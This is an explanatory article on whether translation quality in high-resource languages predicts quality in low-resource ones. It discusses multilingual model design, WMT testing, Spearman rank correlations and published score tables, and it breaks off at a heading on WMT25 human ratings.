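# Does Translation Quality on High-Resource Languages Predict Quality on Low-Resource Languages?

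## How multilingual translation systems are built and tested

Machine translation is the automatic translation of text from one language into another. Developers used to build a separate system for each direction, with one for English to French and another for French to English. A single massively multilingual model replaces thousands of these systems and translates among anywhere from about a hundred to more than a thousand languages.

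Languages differ enormously in how many people use them and how much text they have. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026), a Meta report on a translation system for more than 1,600 languages, cites estimates that slightly less than half of humanity has one of the 20 most used languages as a mother tongue. About 88% speak one of the 200 most used as a first or second language. The remaining 12%, nearly a billion people, speak thousands of other languages. Most of the careful evidence about translation quality concerns a few dozen of the most used languages.

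### Two kinds of system

The older design is the encoder-decoder model. Its encoder turns the source sentence into lists of numbers that represent the content, and its decoder uses them to write the translation one word or word fragment at a time. The model is trained on parallel data, which are sentences or documents paired with their translations. It predicts the next fragment of the human translation, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters to make the translator's wording more likely. The standard example is NLLB-200, from Meta's No Language Left Behind project, which covers about 200 languages. Developers had feared a "curse of multilinguality", in which quality falls as the number of languages grows. According to Alastruey and colleagues, NLLB-200 showed that large-scale data work and the right design could overcome it.

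The newer design starts from a large language model, which has no separate encoder. The model is first trained to continue text from a huge, mostly monolingual collection. This training needs no parallel data, but the model still gains some ability to translate. Users can then ask it for a translation, and developers can train it further for the task. The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (Finkelstein, Caswell and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google did this with its general-purpose Gemma 3 models. Google first trained them on parallel texts, then used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces translations and automatic quality scores serve as the reward.

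To make parallel texts for the better-supported languages, another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote 128 candidate translations of each source text, and an automatic scorer picked the best. This gave up to 10,000 examples per language pair. For additional lower-resource languages, the developers used two human-translated collections. The wider of these, GATITOS, covers about 170 languages but consists of some 4,000 words and short phrases. A model's list of training languages can therefore include languages whose training data was little more than a glossary.

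Language models now dominate the field's yearly competition, the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that all but one of the external entries in 2025 used one. Twenty-three entries used further training of the base model, and eight used prompting alone. Six external teams still mentioned using an encoder-decoder model, and Meta's Omnilingual project built both a language model and an encoder-decoder model. The project's specialised models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, match or beat a general language model with 70 billion. Older methods are also still used where data are scarcest. The conference programme on Machine Translate's *WMT26* page lists an entry for Northern Sámi, a language of northern Scandinavia, that was made by "crossing dictionaries and translating rules".

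### Why one model for many languages

Developers train one model on many languages mainly for cross-lingual transfer, in which what the model learns from one language improves its handling of another. The languages share the same parameters and the same stock of word fragments. Bhojpuri, for example, is a language of northern India and Nepal that is close to Hindi and uses the same script. Many of its words break into fragments that appear often in the Hindi training data, in similar sentence patterns. The model can then form an internal representation of a Bhojpuri sentence close to that of its Hindi counterpart and translate it in much the same way. A model trained only on the Bhojpuri data would have to learn all of this from a far smaller sample.

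Alastruey and colleagues appear to have found this effect when they compared translation quality with the amount of parallel data. Some languages with fewer than 1,000 parallel documents scored as high as languages with a great many. After inspecting those cases by hand, they suspected that the languages were very similar to high-resource ones. They did not test this hypothesis, but it fits the mechanism.

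Transfer helps much more with reading a language than with writing it. To translate out of Bhojpuri, a model only has to recognise enough of the sentence. To translate into Bhojpuri, it has to produce the words and endings that distinguish Bhojpuri from Hindi, which Hindi data cannot supply. The Meta team tested translation from English into 1,560 languages on Bible passages and found that many existing models could interpret a poorly supported language but failed to write anything resembling it. Their own models do better, but the gap remains. They report "non-trivial" performance when translating from 1,600 languages but into only about 1,200, so a claim that a model "supports" a language may be based on only one direction.

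### What counts as low-resource

A high-resource language has a lot of text and translations available for training, and a low-resource language has little. NLLB's developers set the boundary between the two at 1 million parallel documents, most of which are single sentences. Alastruey and colleagues kept that threshold and added three more so that the levels would track translation quality across many more languages.

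| Level | Parallel documents | What that amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| High | over 50 million | most systems translate predictably well |
| Mid | 1 million to 50 million | high-resource by NLLB's single line |
| Low | 40,000 to 1 million | at least a Bible and one more source |
| Extremely low | 1,000 to 40,000 | often a Bible translation or a small purpose-made set |
| Zero | under 1,000 | often a few sentences in a multilingual collection |

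Quality shifts visibly at 1 million documents, and again at around 40,000. These counts don't reflect what the documents contain. The Bible supplies much of the parallel data for languages at the bottom of the table, because it exists in more than 2,000 languages and its verse numbers make translations easy to align. Its subject matter is narrow and its language often old and formal, so 40,000 documents of scripture may be quite different training data from 40,000 documents of news and conversation. The counts are also wrong in places because developers sometimes file data for one variety under another. For example, text in a regional form of Arabic may carry only the general code for Arabic.

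Other authors set a different threshold for "low-resource" or set none. Finkelstein and colleagues call Icelandic and Swahili low-resource without giving a figure, and include Czech to Ukrainian among their examples of low-resource pairs. Kocmi and colleagues identify Bhojpuri and Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, as the two lowest-resource languages in the WMT25 test. Swahili has tens of millions of speakers, a press and a large Wikipedia, while Maasai has nothing comparable. A claim that a model "improves on low-resource languages" may therefore be true of Icelandic but irrelevant to Maasai, and readers have to check which languages each paper means before comparing results.

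### What a test consists of

A full translation test needs source texts, human reference translations, an automatic score and human ratings. Many tests omit the human ratings. WMT25 had all four for most of its main language pairs, and its procedure is a good guide to what careful testing requires.

The organisers first collected recent texts in Czech, English and Japanese from newspaper opinion pieces published in February 2025, threads on the social network Mastodon, chapters of an amateur story and YouTube clips. They aimed for about 9,000 words per type of text. All of it was originally in the source language, because translated text has peculiarities that distort the results. For news, speech and social media, they then kept the documents that a difficulty-predicting model rated hardest. Professional agencies produced the reference translations.

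Sixty systems took part, 36 from competing teams and 24 added by the organisers, including commercial language models and online translators. For most pairs, the organisers combined five automatic scores to choose about 18 systems for human rating. Some of these scores compare the output with the reference, and others compare it only with the source. Most raters followed the Error Span Annotation (ESA) protocol, marking each error as minor or major and then giving the passage a score from 0 to 100. Two people rated each passage. For two of the pairs, raters used a more elaborate scheme in which they also assigned each error to a category and a formula computed the score.

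Nobody had shown that the usual automatic scores work in Bhojpuri or Maasai, so the organisers instead used chrF++, which measures how far the characters and short word sequences of the output overlap with those of the reference. The organisers also used two language models to check the quality of the human references, but left out Bhojpuri and Maasai for the same reason. The automatic ranking in these two languages therefore depended entirely on references that had not been checked in this way.

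### How testing came to centre on high-resource pairs

WMT began as a workshop in 2006 and has run every year since. In 2025, humans rated 16 language pairs. Thirteen went from English into Egyptian Arabic, Bhojpuri, Simplified Chinese, Czech, Estonian, Icelandic, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Maasai, Russian, Serbian and Ukrainian; the others were Czech to German, Czech to Ukrainian and Japanese to Chinese. Bhojpuri and Maasai were new that year. Another 15 pairs, all from English, received only automatic scores. Their target languages included Bengali, Kannada, Lithuanian and Marathi. No pair had a low-resource source language, so the results don't cover translation from Maasai, for example.

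Funding influences which languages are included. In 2025 a different partner sponsored each pair, paying for translators and raters, and the languages that find sponsors are those backed by a university, a national institute or a technology company. WMT (2026) lists 23 directions, again with no low-resource source language, and thanks, among others, the Árni Magnússon Institute for Icelandic Studies, the Institute of the Estonian Language, the Council for Ligurian Linguistic Heritage and the Istitut Ladin Micurà de Rü. Icelandic, Estonian, Ligurian and Ladin are all on the list. Ligurian and Ladin, both minority languages of Italy, are new, as are Northern Sámi, Kazakh, Belarusian and Eastern Armenian. Bhojpuri and Maasai were dropped. Maasai had been the only language from sub-Saharan Africa, and its removal means that progress on it cannot be followed from one year's competition to the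 next.

Qualified translators for smaller languages are as hard to find as funding. Many speakers are older and bilingual in a national language such as Spanish, not in English, while their children are more comfortable in English or the national language than in their parents' language. A test that starts from English therefore has few qualified translators to draw on, and developers without them improvise. In *Pterodactyl*, Garland and Berger (2026) built an automatic evaluator for WMT26 and needed examples of good and bad Northern Sámi translations to tune it, but neither of them speaks the language. They took 2,000 passages from the training data, treated half as error-free, and damaged the other half at random by dropping words, inserting others and changing punctuation. They say this is nowhere near a real development set. A system that has learned to spot random damage may well miss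 a fluent sentence that means the wrong thing.

Model developers mostly use existing test sets. *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026) presents a translation model from the company Cohere that supports 50 languages, none of them native to sub-Saharan Africa or the Americas. Its scores come from the WMT26 texts, with another company's language model as judge, and from WMT24++, a set of English texts with human translations into 55 languages and dialects. The human ratings in the report's tables cover nine languages, all high-resource, and are used to compare the difficulty of two test sets. The report also compares Cohere's model with systems that support far more languages, such as Meta's Muse Glimmer, which supports about 140 according to *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026). The comparison does not cover at least 90 of those languages.

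Google's TranslateGemma has a wider gap between the languages used in training and those tested. The models were trained on data in well over a hundred languages. The automatic evaluation covers 55 directions, all from English, and includes only two sub-Saharan languages, Swahili and Zulu. Human raters judged ten directions. Finkelstein and colleagues suppose that their largest model gained most from the many languages in its training data, but they acknowledge that they have not directly confirmed this by experiment. *Reference-Free Post-Training of Open Large Language Models for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) runs its comparisons on groups of 21 to 46 languages. Among these reports, only Omnilingual MT has broad testing, with a purpose-built test set in 275 languages and human judgements for 161 directions, though most of its 1,600 languages are tested only on the Bible.

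### The transfer assumption

Anyone who relies on such results when using the system in an untested language is making the transfer assumption, that results on high-resource languages hold for low-resource ones. Developers sometimes make it too, even during training. The Cohere team wanted difficult source texts to train on, so they translated candidate documents into a randomly chosen high-resource language and discarded those whose translations were nearly free of errors. This filter would discard a text that is easy to translate into Spanish, even though it may be hard to translate into Maltese, which the model also supports. In a later training step, the team used a language model as judge. That step improved some scores, especially accuracy of meaning, but made a few low-resource languages worse because the judge was weak in them. The average over 14 languages barely changed, from 80.1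 to 80.0, and the team had to add another step to correct the decline in those languages.

They noticed because they had scores for the languages concerned. Someone who deploys a system in a language without scores doesn't get that warning and usually can't easily spot the problem themselves. A clinic that sends out instructions in Maasai probably has few staff who can read them, and its patients may not know English well enough to check them against the original. If the clinic chose its system because it translates German and Japanese well, it may not discover the errors until a patient takes the wrong dose.

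## What a high-resource score could predict: a level, a ranking or a gain

A clinic that chooses a translation system because it translates German and Japanese well may make any of three predictions about its Maasai translations. A prediction about the level is that the Maasai translations will be good because the German ones are. A prediction about the ranking is that the system with the best German will also have the best Maasai of those available, even if that Maasai is poor. A prediction about the gain is that an update with better German scores will also improve the Maasai. The transfer assumption combines these predictions, but they need different tests, and one can be right when another is wrong.

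### Testing a level

The level is the easiest prediction to refute. A tester uses one system to translate the same sentences into German and Maasai, then compares the scores. A large difference refutes the prediction for that system.

*M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of language models, includes translation of the same source sentences into 29 languages, scored by how much of the meaning is preserved. The average score is 0.88 for German, 0.89 for Portuguese and 0.87 for French, but 0.29 for Fijian, 0.30 for Quechua and 0.31 for Guarani. Using the German average as an estimate for Fijian would give a score about three times too high.

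A looser form of the prediction could still be true despite such a result. If every system scored lower in Fijian than in German by about the same amount, a user could get a fair estimate of a system's Fijian score by subtracting that amount from its German score. But someone would first have to test at least one system in Fijian to find the amount, and it may be different for Swahili.

### Testing a ranking

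A ranking test needs several systems, each with a score in both languages. The usual measure of agreement is Spearman's rho. The tester orders the *n* systems from best to worst in each language and takes, for each system, the difference *d* between its two ranks. Then

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where Σd² is the sum of the squared differences. Identical orders give 1, exactly reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders give something near 0. The formula assumes that no two systems tie. If some do, they share the average of their ranks, and rho is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two lists of ranks.

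Suppose that four systems have these invented scores out of 100:

| System | German | Maasai | Rank in German | Rank in Maasai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 42 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 86 | 37 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 81 | 30 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 74 | 20 | 4 | 4 |

Every *d* is 0, so ρ = 1, and a buyer who had seen only the German column would rightly choose A. But the Maasai scores are 50.5 points lower on average, so the German scores don't predict their level. If the buyer requires a score of at least 70 to send out translations unchecked, all four systems qualify in German but none does in Maasai, and a buyer relying on the German scores would wrongly skip checking the Maasai translations.

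If B and C changed places in Maasai, two systems would have *d* = 1, Σd² would be 2, and ρ would be 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. That is a high correlation, but with only four systems, chance alone would produce a ρ of 0.8 or more one time in six, because 4 of the 24 possible orders give such a value.

The choice of systems also affects rho. If four strong systems have unrelated rankings in the two languages, with Σd² = 10, rho is 0. Adding a fifth system that is the worst in both languages raises rho to 0.5, but this doesn't help a buyer choose among the four strong ones. A high rho across systems of widely varying quality may therefore be little help in choosing between the top two.

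### Testing a gain

A gain is the score after a change to a system minus the score before it, in the same language. The tester computes this difference for the high-resource languages and for the low-resource ones, using the same sentences and changing nothing else. The weaker prediction is that both differences have the same sign, and the stronger one is that they are also about the same size. A single change is weak evidence because the two signs will often agree by chance, so the tester has to repeat the comparison over many changes.

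Predicting whether a change improves a system amounts to ranking two systems, the versions before and after the change. That prediction can be wrong even when ρ stays at 1. Suppose D's developer adds a lot of German text to the training data, and D's German score rises from 74 to 79 while its Maasai score falls from 20 to 17. D is still last in both languages and ρ is still 1, but users who installed the update for better German now get worse Maasai translations.

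### Correlation across languages and correlation across systems

Published correlations often address a different question from whether quality on high-resource languages predicts quality on low-resource ones. In a table with a row for each system and a column for each language, reading along a row shows whether that system does better in languages with more data. Comparing two columns, or the averages of two groups of columns, shows whether the systems rank in the same order. Spearman's rho can measure either relationship.

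*M-GATE* gives an example of the relationship across languages. It uses each language's share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, as a stand-in for how much of that language the models saw in training. Over the 29 languages, the rho between that share and the average translation score is 0.85, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.67 to 0.94. This is good evidence that a language with few web pages will have poor translations, but it doesn't help in choosing a system, because it ranks languages rather than systems.

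The two correlations can be completely different. If the Maasai scores in the invented table were reversed, so that A scored 20 and D scored 42, every system would still do far better in German than in Maasai, as expected from the difference in data. But ρ across the four systems would be −1, and a buyer who chose by German scores would pick the worst system for Maasai.

### What each prediction needs in order to hold

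Predicting a level requires that a score of 60 in Maasai stand for the same quality as 60 in German, which is doubtful for many automatic scores. Predicting a ranking only requires scores that put the systems in the right order within each language, so the tester could even use a learned metric for German and chrF++ for Maasai. Predicting the sign of a gain also requires only the right order within each language, but comparing the sizes of two gains requires matching scales.

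A ranking depends more heavily on the developers' priorities. Systems whose developers divide training effort among languages in similar ways are likely to keep their order from one language to the next, but many developers divide it differently. *NiuTrans.LMT* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents models for 60 languages and compares them with Seed-X, ByteDance's 7-billion-parameter model for 28 languages. On the 27 languages that both cover, Seed-X is slightly ahead of the largest NiuTrans.LMT model, by 89.07 to 88.94 on the learned metric COMET. This lead is no evidence about the other 33 languages, which Seed-X's developers did not set out to support. Alastruey and colleagues similarly describe the recent translation improvements of large language models in general as dominated by high-resource languages.

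All three predictions also require that no component fails outright on the target language. The component most likely to fail is the tokenizer, which cuts text into fragments from a fixed vocabulary before the rest of the model processes it. Developers usually derive the vocabulary from a sample of text, so languages with a large share of the sample are cut into long fragments and the others into short pieces or single characters. Shang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model and Data for Multilingual Machine Translation*, measured this with a length ratio, the number of fragments in a translated sentence divided by the number in its English original. A ratio of 3 means that the model has to make three times as many predictions to write the translation as to write the English sentence, and any of them can be wrong. Over their 46 languages, NLLB's tokenizer had consistently low ratios,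 and Gemma 3's was the most balanced among those of the open language models. In the extreme case, the vocabulary lacks a letter altogether and the system cannot write it, even if it translates well into high-resource languages such as German.

Alastruey and colleagues enlarged their models' vocabulary to 256,000 fragments and improved how their tokenizer, the software that splits text into those fragments, handles poorly supported scripts. Where a developer hasn't done this work, the level of translation quality in low-resource languages suffers, but the ranking of competing systems may not change if they share the fault. For example, TranslateGemma and the models of Shang and colleagues both start from Gemma 3 and its tokenizer. If that tokenizer served Maasai badly, it would hold both back.

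### The 103-language study

A gain in quality for one group of languages can reduce quality for another. The classic demonstration is a Google study, *Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation in the Wild* (Arivazhagan, Bapna and colleagues, 2019), which trained encoder-decoder models on 25 billion sentence pairs from the web, covering 102 languages to and from English. The smallest languages had about 35,000 sentence pairs and the largest had 2 billion. The study first trained a separate baseline model for each of the 204 directions, then trained a single model of about the same size, 400 million parameters, on all of them at once. The 204 directions therefore had to share about as many parameters as each had in its own baseline model.

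They also sampled each language for training the shared model in proportion to p^(1/T), where *p* is the language's share of the data and T is a "temperature". At T = 1, languages appear in their natural proportions, so the largest appears about 57,000 times as often as the smallest. The ratio falls to about 9 at T = 5 and about 1.1 at T = 100.

The scores are in BLEU, an older metric that measures, from 0 to 100, how much the output's words and short phrases overlap with those of a reference translation. They are averaged separately over the 25 languages with the most data and the 25 with the least, which leaves out the 52 languages in between.

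| Model | Into English, top 25 | Into English, bottom 25 | From English, top 25 | From English, bottom 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 37.61 | 21.63 | 29.34 | 11.72 |
| Shared, T = 1 | 34.60 | 18.14 | 28.63 | 6.24 |
| Shared, T = 100 | 33.25 | 27.32 | 27.20 | 12.87 |
| Shared, T = 5 | 33.85 | 26.96 | 28.03 | 12.75 |
| Shared, T = 5, 1.3 billion parameters, wide | 37.13 | 27.75 | 28.36 | 11.14 |
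| Shared, T = 5, 1.3 billion parameters, deep | 37.47 | 31.21 | 29.46 | 12.52 |

Moving from separate models to the shared model at T = 5 lowered scores for translation into English by 3.8 points in the top 25 languages and raised them by 5.3 in the bottom 25. For translation from English, the top group lost 1.3 points and the bottom group gained 1.0. A developer with only high-resource test sets would have seen only the losses and concluded that sharing a model was a mistake.

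Temperature is a more extreme case. Going from T = 5 back to T = 1 improves the top group by 0.75 points into English and 0.6 from English, and a developer testing on German and French might well accept these small gains. But the bottom group loses 8.8 points into English and 6.5 from English, about half its score in the latter direction.

Arivazhagan and colleagues also trained models of the same size on 10, 25, 50 and 102 languages and compared them on the 10 languages common to all four. Quality fell for all 10 as the number of languages grew, and it fell most for those with more data. They attribute this to competition for limited capacity. Languages with little data gain from what the model learns from the others, while languages with a lot of data gain little from the others and lose capacity to them.

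If capacity is the constraint, a larger model should ease the conflict, and it largely did. The deep model, with about three times the parameters and 48 layers in all, almost matched the separate models for the top 25 languages into English and beat them by 9.6 points for the bottom 25. The extra capacity therefore helped both groups into English. From English, the deep model gained 1.4 points over the small shared model for the top group but lost 0.2 for the bottom group. The wide model, which had about as many parameters as the deep one in half as many layers, gained 0.3 and lost 1.6. The reported explanation is that the wide model overfitted the low-resource languages, learning the peculiarities of their few training sentences instead of patterns that hold for new ones.

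Bapna and Firat (2019), in *Exploring Massively Multilingual, Massive Neural Machine Translation*, reported that a model with 128 layers and over 6 billion parameters raised quality by an average of 5 BLEU points across all the languages. This average doesn't show which languages gained. BLEU scores are also hard to compare across languages, because the overlap between a translation and its reference depends on how a language builds its words. This makes comparisons of the size of these gains less reliable, but it is less likely to explain a change of sign within each language group.

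### Gains that differ in size or from one low-resource language to another

Averages over 25 languages can also hide differences among the low-resource ones. Mueller, Nicolai and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages*, trained models on Bible translations with up to 1,107 source languages. Adding languages often improved translation, but adding too many made it worse, and the best number depended on the source language. Even training on related languages improved translation for some languages and worsened it for others. A gain in one low-resource language is therefore weak evidence of a gain in another.

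Sometimes high-resource languages benefit more. Lee, Thillainathan and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-Trained Multilingual Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, compared a model trained from scratch with mBART, which had first learned to reconstruct text in many languages. Both were then trained on 100,000 sentence pairs from the web per language. For translation from English, this pre-training raised the BLEU score from 9.0 to 29.4 into French, from 8.7 to 20.9 into Hindi, and from 0.2 to 1.2 into Kannada, a southern Indian language absent from mBART's pre-training. A developer who tested only French would have been right that mBART helps in the other two languages, but the translations into Kannada were still useless.

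### The trade-off in language models

The conflict between language groups persists in today's designs, though it looks milder. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, ran 774 training experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters. They measured loss, which is how badly a model predicts unseen text, so a lower figure is better. For a model with *N* parameters that trains on *K* languages, with *D* units of text in each, they fitted the formula

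L = L∞ + A·K^φ / N^α + B·K^ψ / D^β

where L∞ is the loss that no amount of training removes and the other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. The exponent φ came out at 0.11. Because it is positive, adding languages raises the loss through the term for model size, which is the competition for capacity seen in 2019. The exponent ψ came out at −0.04, and its negative sign means that each language needs slightly less text of its own as others join.

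By this formula, a developer who wants to cover four times as many languages without harming the original ones needs a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total, which takes about 3.8 times the computation. These figures assume that the model sees every language equally often. They are based on how well the model predicts text, as Longpre and colleagues did not measure translation quality.

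Two 2025 experiments on translation itself seem to contradict each other. In *Asymmetric Conflict and Synergy in Post-training for LLM-based Multilingual Machine Translation*, Zheng, Wen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on 5 to 50 languages together and compared them with copies fine-tuned on one language at a time. On the strongest base model, with 50 languages, joint training made translation into English 8 to 11 COMET points worse in all eight language groups, and translation from English up to 0.9 points better. The loss was smaller on a larger model. But *The Effect of Language Diversity When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Translation* (2025), from the University of Amsterdam, covers 132 translation directions and reports better translation in every category as the variety of languages in fine-tuning grew.

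Luo and colleagues offer an explanation for the losses that would also account for some of the disagreement. Fine-tuning data for many languages usually comes from collections in which the same sentences exist in every language. When a model is trained on these in both directions, one English sentence is the correct answer to dozens of different sources. The model learns to produce familiar English sentences and relies too little on the source, so its translations are fluent but wrong. When Luo and colleagues replaced the into-English and into-Chinese examples with unrelated sentences, the collapse disappeared. Keeping only 5% of the original examples also worked. Zheng and colleagues drew most of their data from collections of this type, so at least part of the loss they found may come from the data rather than from competition between languages.

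The same paper has unusually good material for a gain test, because Luo and colleagues added the components of their training one at a time and scored each version on high-, medium- and low-resource languages. For their 4-billion-parameter model, the changes in COMET score were:

| Step | From English, high | From English, low | Into English, high | Into English, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | +3.09 | +20.70 | −2.05 | −1.58 |
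| Cutting the repeated into-English and into-Chinese examples | +0.08 | +1.17 | +3.67 | +6.94 |
| More pre-training on text in the 60 languages | +1.23 | +8.46 | +0.48 | +5.30 |
| A second translation in the prompt | −0.05 | −0.08 | +0.03 | +0.05 |
| Reinforcement learning | +0.45 | +0.79 | +0.46 | +0.53 |

Adding the corresponding figures for Chinese to the table would give 20 comparisons between high- and low-resource languages. The two changes have the same sign in 19 of them, and in the exception both are smaller than 0.1. The signs agreed far less often in the 2019 study, probably because it made a different kind of change. Lowering the temperature in that study took training time from small languages and gave it to large ones, so the large languages gained and the small ones lost. The steps here mostly added something for every language, or repaired a fault on the English and Chinese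 side that affected all the languages.

The sizes of the gains agree much less well. Further pre-training on about 90 billion tokens (word fragments) raised COMET scores for translation from English by 1.23 points for the high-resource languages and 8.46 for the low-resource ones, assuming that COMET is reliable for the latter. A developer with only the high-resource scores could reasonably have decided that 1.23 points did not justify the expense.

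## Checking the prediction against published results

The newest scores for testing these predictions come from WMT26, but language models did most of the judging in its published per-language system tables. WMT25 has human ratings for individual systems. Meta's Omnilingual MT project covers far more low-resource languages than either competition, but its system tables rely on the automatic metric chrF++.

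### WMT26: the German winner and the Icelandic winner

To compare North Small Translate with its rivals, Kocmi and colleagues at Cohere ran 15 systems on the WMT26 texts in the languages their model supports. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored each translation from 0 to 100 without seeing a reference, averaging one score for accuracy of meaning and one for fluency. Twelve systems had an overall average of at least 70:

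| System | Developer | German | French | Icelandic | Estonian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Small Translate | Cohere | 89.7 | 90.2 | 67.9 | 72.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Google | 89.6 | 90.4 | 41.3 | 53.1 |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | 87.7 | 88.7 | 69.1 | 72.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | Alibaba | 87.0 | 81.9 | 71.4 | 75.6 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | Mistral | 86.8 | 88.1 | 48.8 | 61.1 |
| DeepL NextGen | DeepL | 86.4 | 86.6 | 67.2 | 81.0 |
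| GLM 5.2 | Z.ai | 85.9 | 89.1 | 65.1 | 77.3 |
| Command A+ | Cohere | 84.5 | 85.5 | 53.7 | 65.9 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | Meta | 84.1 | 83.8 | 65.7 | 73.8 |
| Command A Translate | Cohere | 83.4 | 84.2 | 42.1 | 51.1 |
| Inkling Small | Thinking Machines Lab | 82.0 | 82.2 | 69.2 | 73.1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | OpenAI | 79.1 | 82.5 | 55.7 | 62.5 |

The systems rank in a similar order for German and French, with a rho of 0.68. Rho is only 0.12 between German and Icelandic and 0.05 between German and Estonian, so the German scores are almost useless for choosing among these systems in either language. The Icelandic and Estonian rankings agree much more closely, with a rho of 0.71, although the two languages are unrelated. Both languages have far more data than Maasai and probably belong to the middle level by Meta's document counts. The ranking prediction can therefore fail even for languages that are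 well above the lowest level of data.

Gemma 4 31B is the clearest case of German quality failing to predict Icelandic quality. It is within 0.1 points of the best German score but has the worst Icelandic score of the 12 systems. Inkling Small is second to last in German and second best in Icelandic. A shortage of data can't fully explain Gemma's Icelandic result, because Gemma also scores only 55.4 in Hungarian, which has far more text. Gemma averages 88.4 across Middle Eastern and Asian languages, the best of all the systems, so Google may have put more training effort into those languages.

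The choice of system also matters more in the smaller languages. The best and worst of the 12 systems are 10.6 points apart in German but 30.1 apart in Icelandic. Picking the wrong system makes little difference in German, but in Icelandic it can mean getting a translation that needs rewriting instead of a usable one.

These tables also let us compare gains across languages. Command A+ and North Small Translate have the same foundation, and further training for translation added 5.2 points in German, 14.2 in Icelandic and 6.7 in Estonian. All three gains are positive, as the weaker gain prediction requires. Moving from Mistral Large 3 to the smaller Mistral Medium 3.5 lowers the German score by 0.9 points, which a buyer would probably accept for a cheaper model, but it lowers the Icelandic score by 20.3.

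A language model produced all of these scores, and it may score Icelandic less accurately than German. Kocmi and colleagues checked an earlier model, GPT-5.4, against human labels for 24,000 translated passages in 10 languages. Its judgments matched the human labels on which of two translations was better, or whether they tied, in about 51% of comparisons, compared with 45% for the learned metric xCOMET. That rate is modest for single passages, though errors partly cancel when scores are averaged over a whole test. The paper discloses a conflict of interest, since its lead author helps to organise the WMT task.

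### A second WMT26 ranking

*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) ranks the WMT26 systems in 21 language pairs, including several with low-resource targets. The judge is GPT-4.1-mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model, which checks for accuracy, fluency and consistency errors in separate passes. Each passage's score is the negative sum of its error severities.

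Their table lists 23 machine translation systems. Ranking these within each language and comparing the order with the German one gives the following values of rho, first for all 23 and then for the ten that rank highest in German:

| Target language (from English) | All 23 systems | Ten best in German |
|---|---|---|
| Czech | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| Ligurian | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| Kazakh | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| Icelandic | 0.76 | 0.50 |
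| Ladin | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| Northern Sámi | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Armenian | 0.70 | 0.21 |

The high values in the left-hand column are partly due to small general-purpose models that are weak in every language. Among the ten best models, the agreement is lower for every language, even Czech, and it nearly disappears for Armenian.

Most of the disagreement between the German and Armenian rankings comes from Cohere's two systems. Its competition entry, CAT+ (North Small Translate), ranks first in German and 18th in Armenian, and Command A+ ranks 9th and 28th. Armenian isn't among the 50 languages that Cohere lists for the model. Without the two Cohere systems, rho between German and Armenian rises from 0.70 to 0.89 across the remaining 21. A buyer could have anticipated the drop in Armenian by reading the list of supported languages, but a list would not have revealed Gemma's weakness in Icelandic,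 which only shows up in testing.

Some of the rankings in the smallest languages are hard to believe. Cohere's entry also comes first in Northern Sámi, which isn't on its list either, and GPT-OSS 120B, which ranks 19th in German and 20th in Kazakh, comes first in Ladin. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, is probably too weak in these languages to detect a bad translation. The high rho for Northern Sámi may then mean only that the judge gave high scores for the same systems' style in both languages.

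The judge also made mistakes in larger languages. It placed human translations made from scratch in the middle of the table, with an average rank of 13.3, and put Gemini 3.1 Pro 17th in German. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026), which analyses the human ratings released by the WMT26 organisers, reports that people rated the from-scratch translations highest and that Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the six strongest systems.

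### What people thought of the WMT26 translations

Kanojia and colleagues entered WMT26 with translations from seven models, using an automatic scorer to pick one candidate for each document. People later rated the chosen translations under the ESA protocol. For each language pair, the team reports its own average and how far it fell below the average of the six strongest systems (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and the competition entries TRIVE, Wayfinder, Lumen and UvA-MT). Adding the two figures gives the six systems' average, which is about 82 from English into Armenian and Icelandic, 81 or 82 into Kazakh, 80 into Estonian, 77 into Belarusian and 69 into German.

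The best systems scored much higher on Armenian than on German, but Kanojia and colleagues warn that ESA scores are not comparable across language pairs. Each language has different raters, some stricter than others, and different documents, 198 for Armenian and 68 for German. The ratings still show that speakers of Armenian and Kazakh found the output of the six strongest systems largely acceptable.

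The openly available models, most of which specialise in translation, did much worse. For 75 Belarusian passages, the automatic scorer had picked a candidate from one of these models. People gave those candidates an average of 41.5, compared with 65.5 for the six strongest systems on the same passages. This 24-point gap is wider than the 14 to 17 points found for such models over all the language pairs. But it comes from few passages, all chosen because the scorer had preferred these models, so it doesn't show how any single model does on Belarusian in general.

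One cause of collapse is output in the wrong language. In an earlier version of the selection, 63 of the 198 translations chosen for Belarusian were in Ukrainian or Russian. Of those chosen for Kazakh, 54 were in the wrong language, nearly all in Russian, although the two languages are unrelated. Armenian had 14 such translations, and German, Icelandic, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Ukrainian had none. A test limited to high-resource languages would not have revealed the problem, because the models switch from a language with little data to a neighbouring one with more.

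The human ratings also give an idea of how noisy any ranking is, because the order depends on how the scores are averaged, which the release doesn't specify. Averaging over passages puts the Kanojia entry 13th among 44 systems, and averaging within each document first puts it 20th. With the same change, human post-editing, in which a person corrects a machine translation, moves from 8th to 2nd. Differences of a few places between German and a low-resource language therefore mean little, but a drop from 1st to 18th is harder to dismiss.

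### Human ratings of single systems: WMT25

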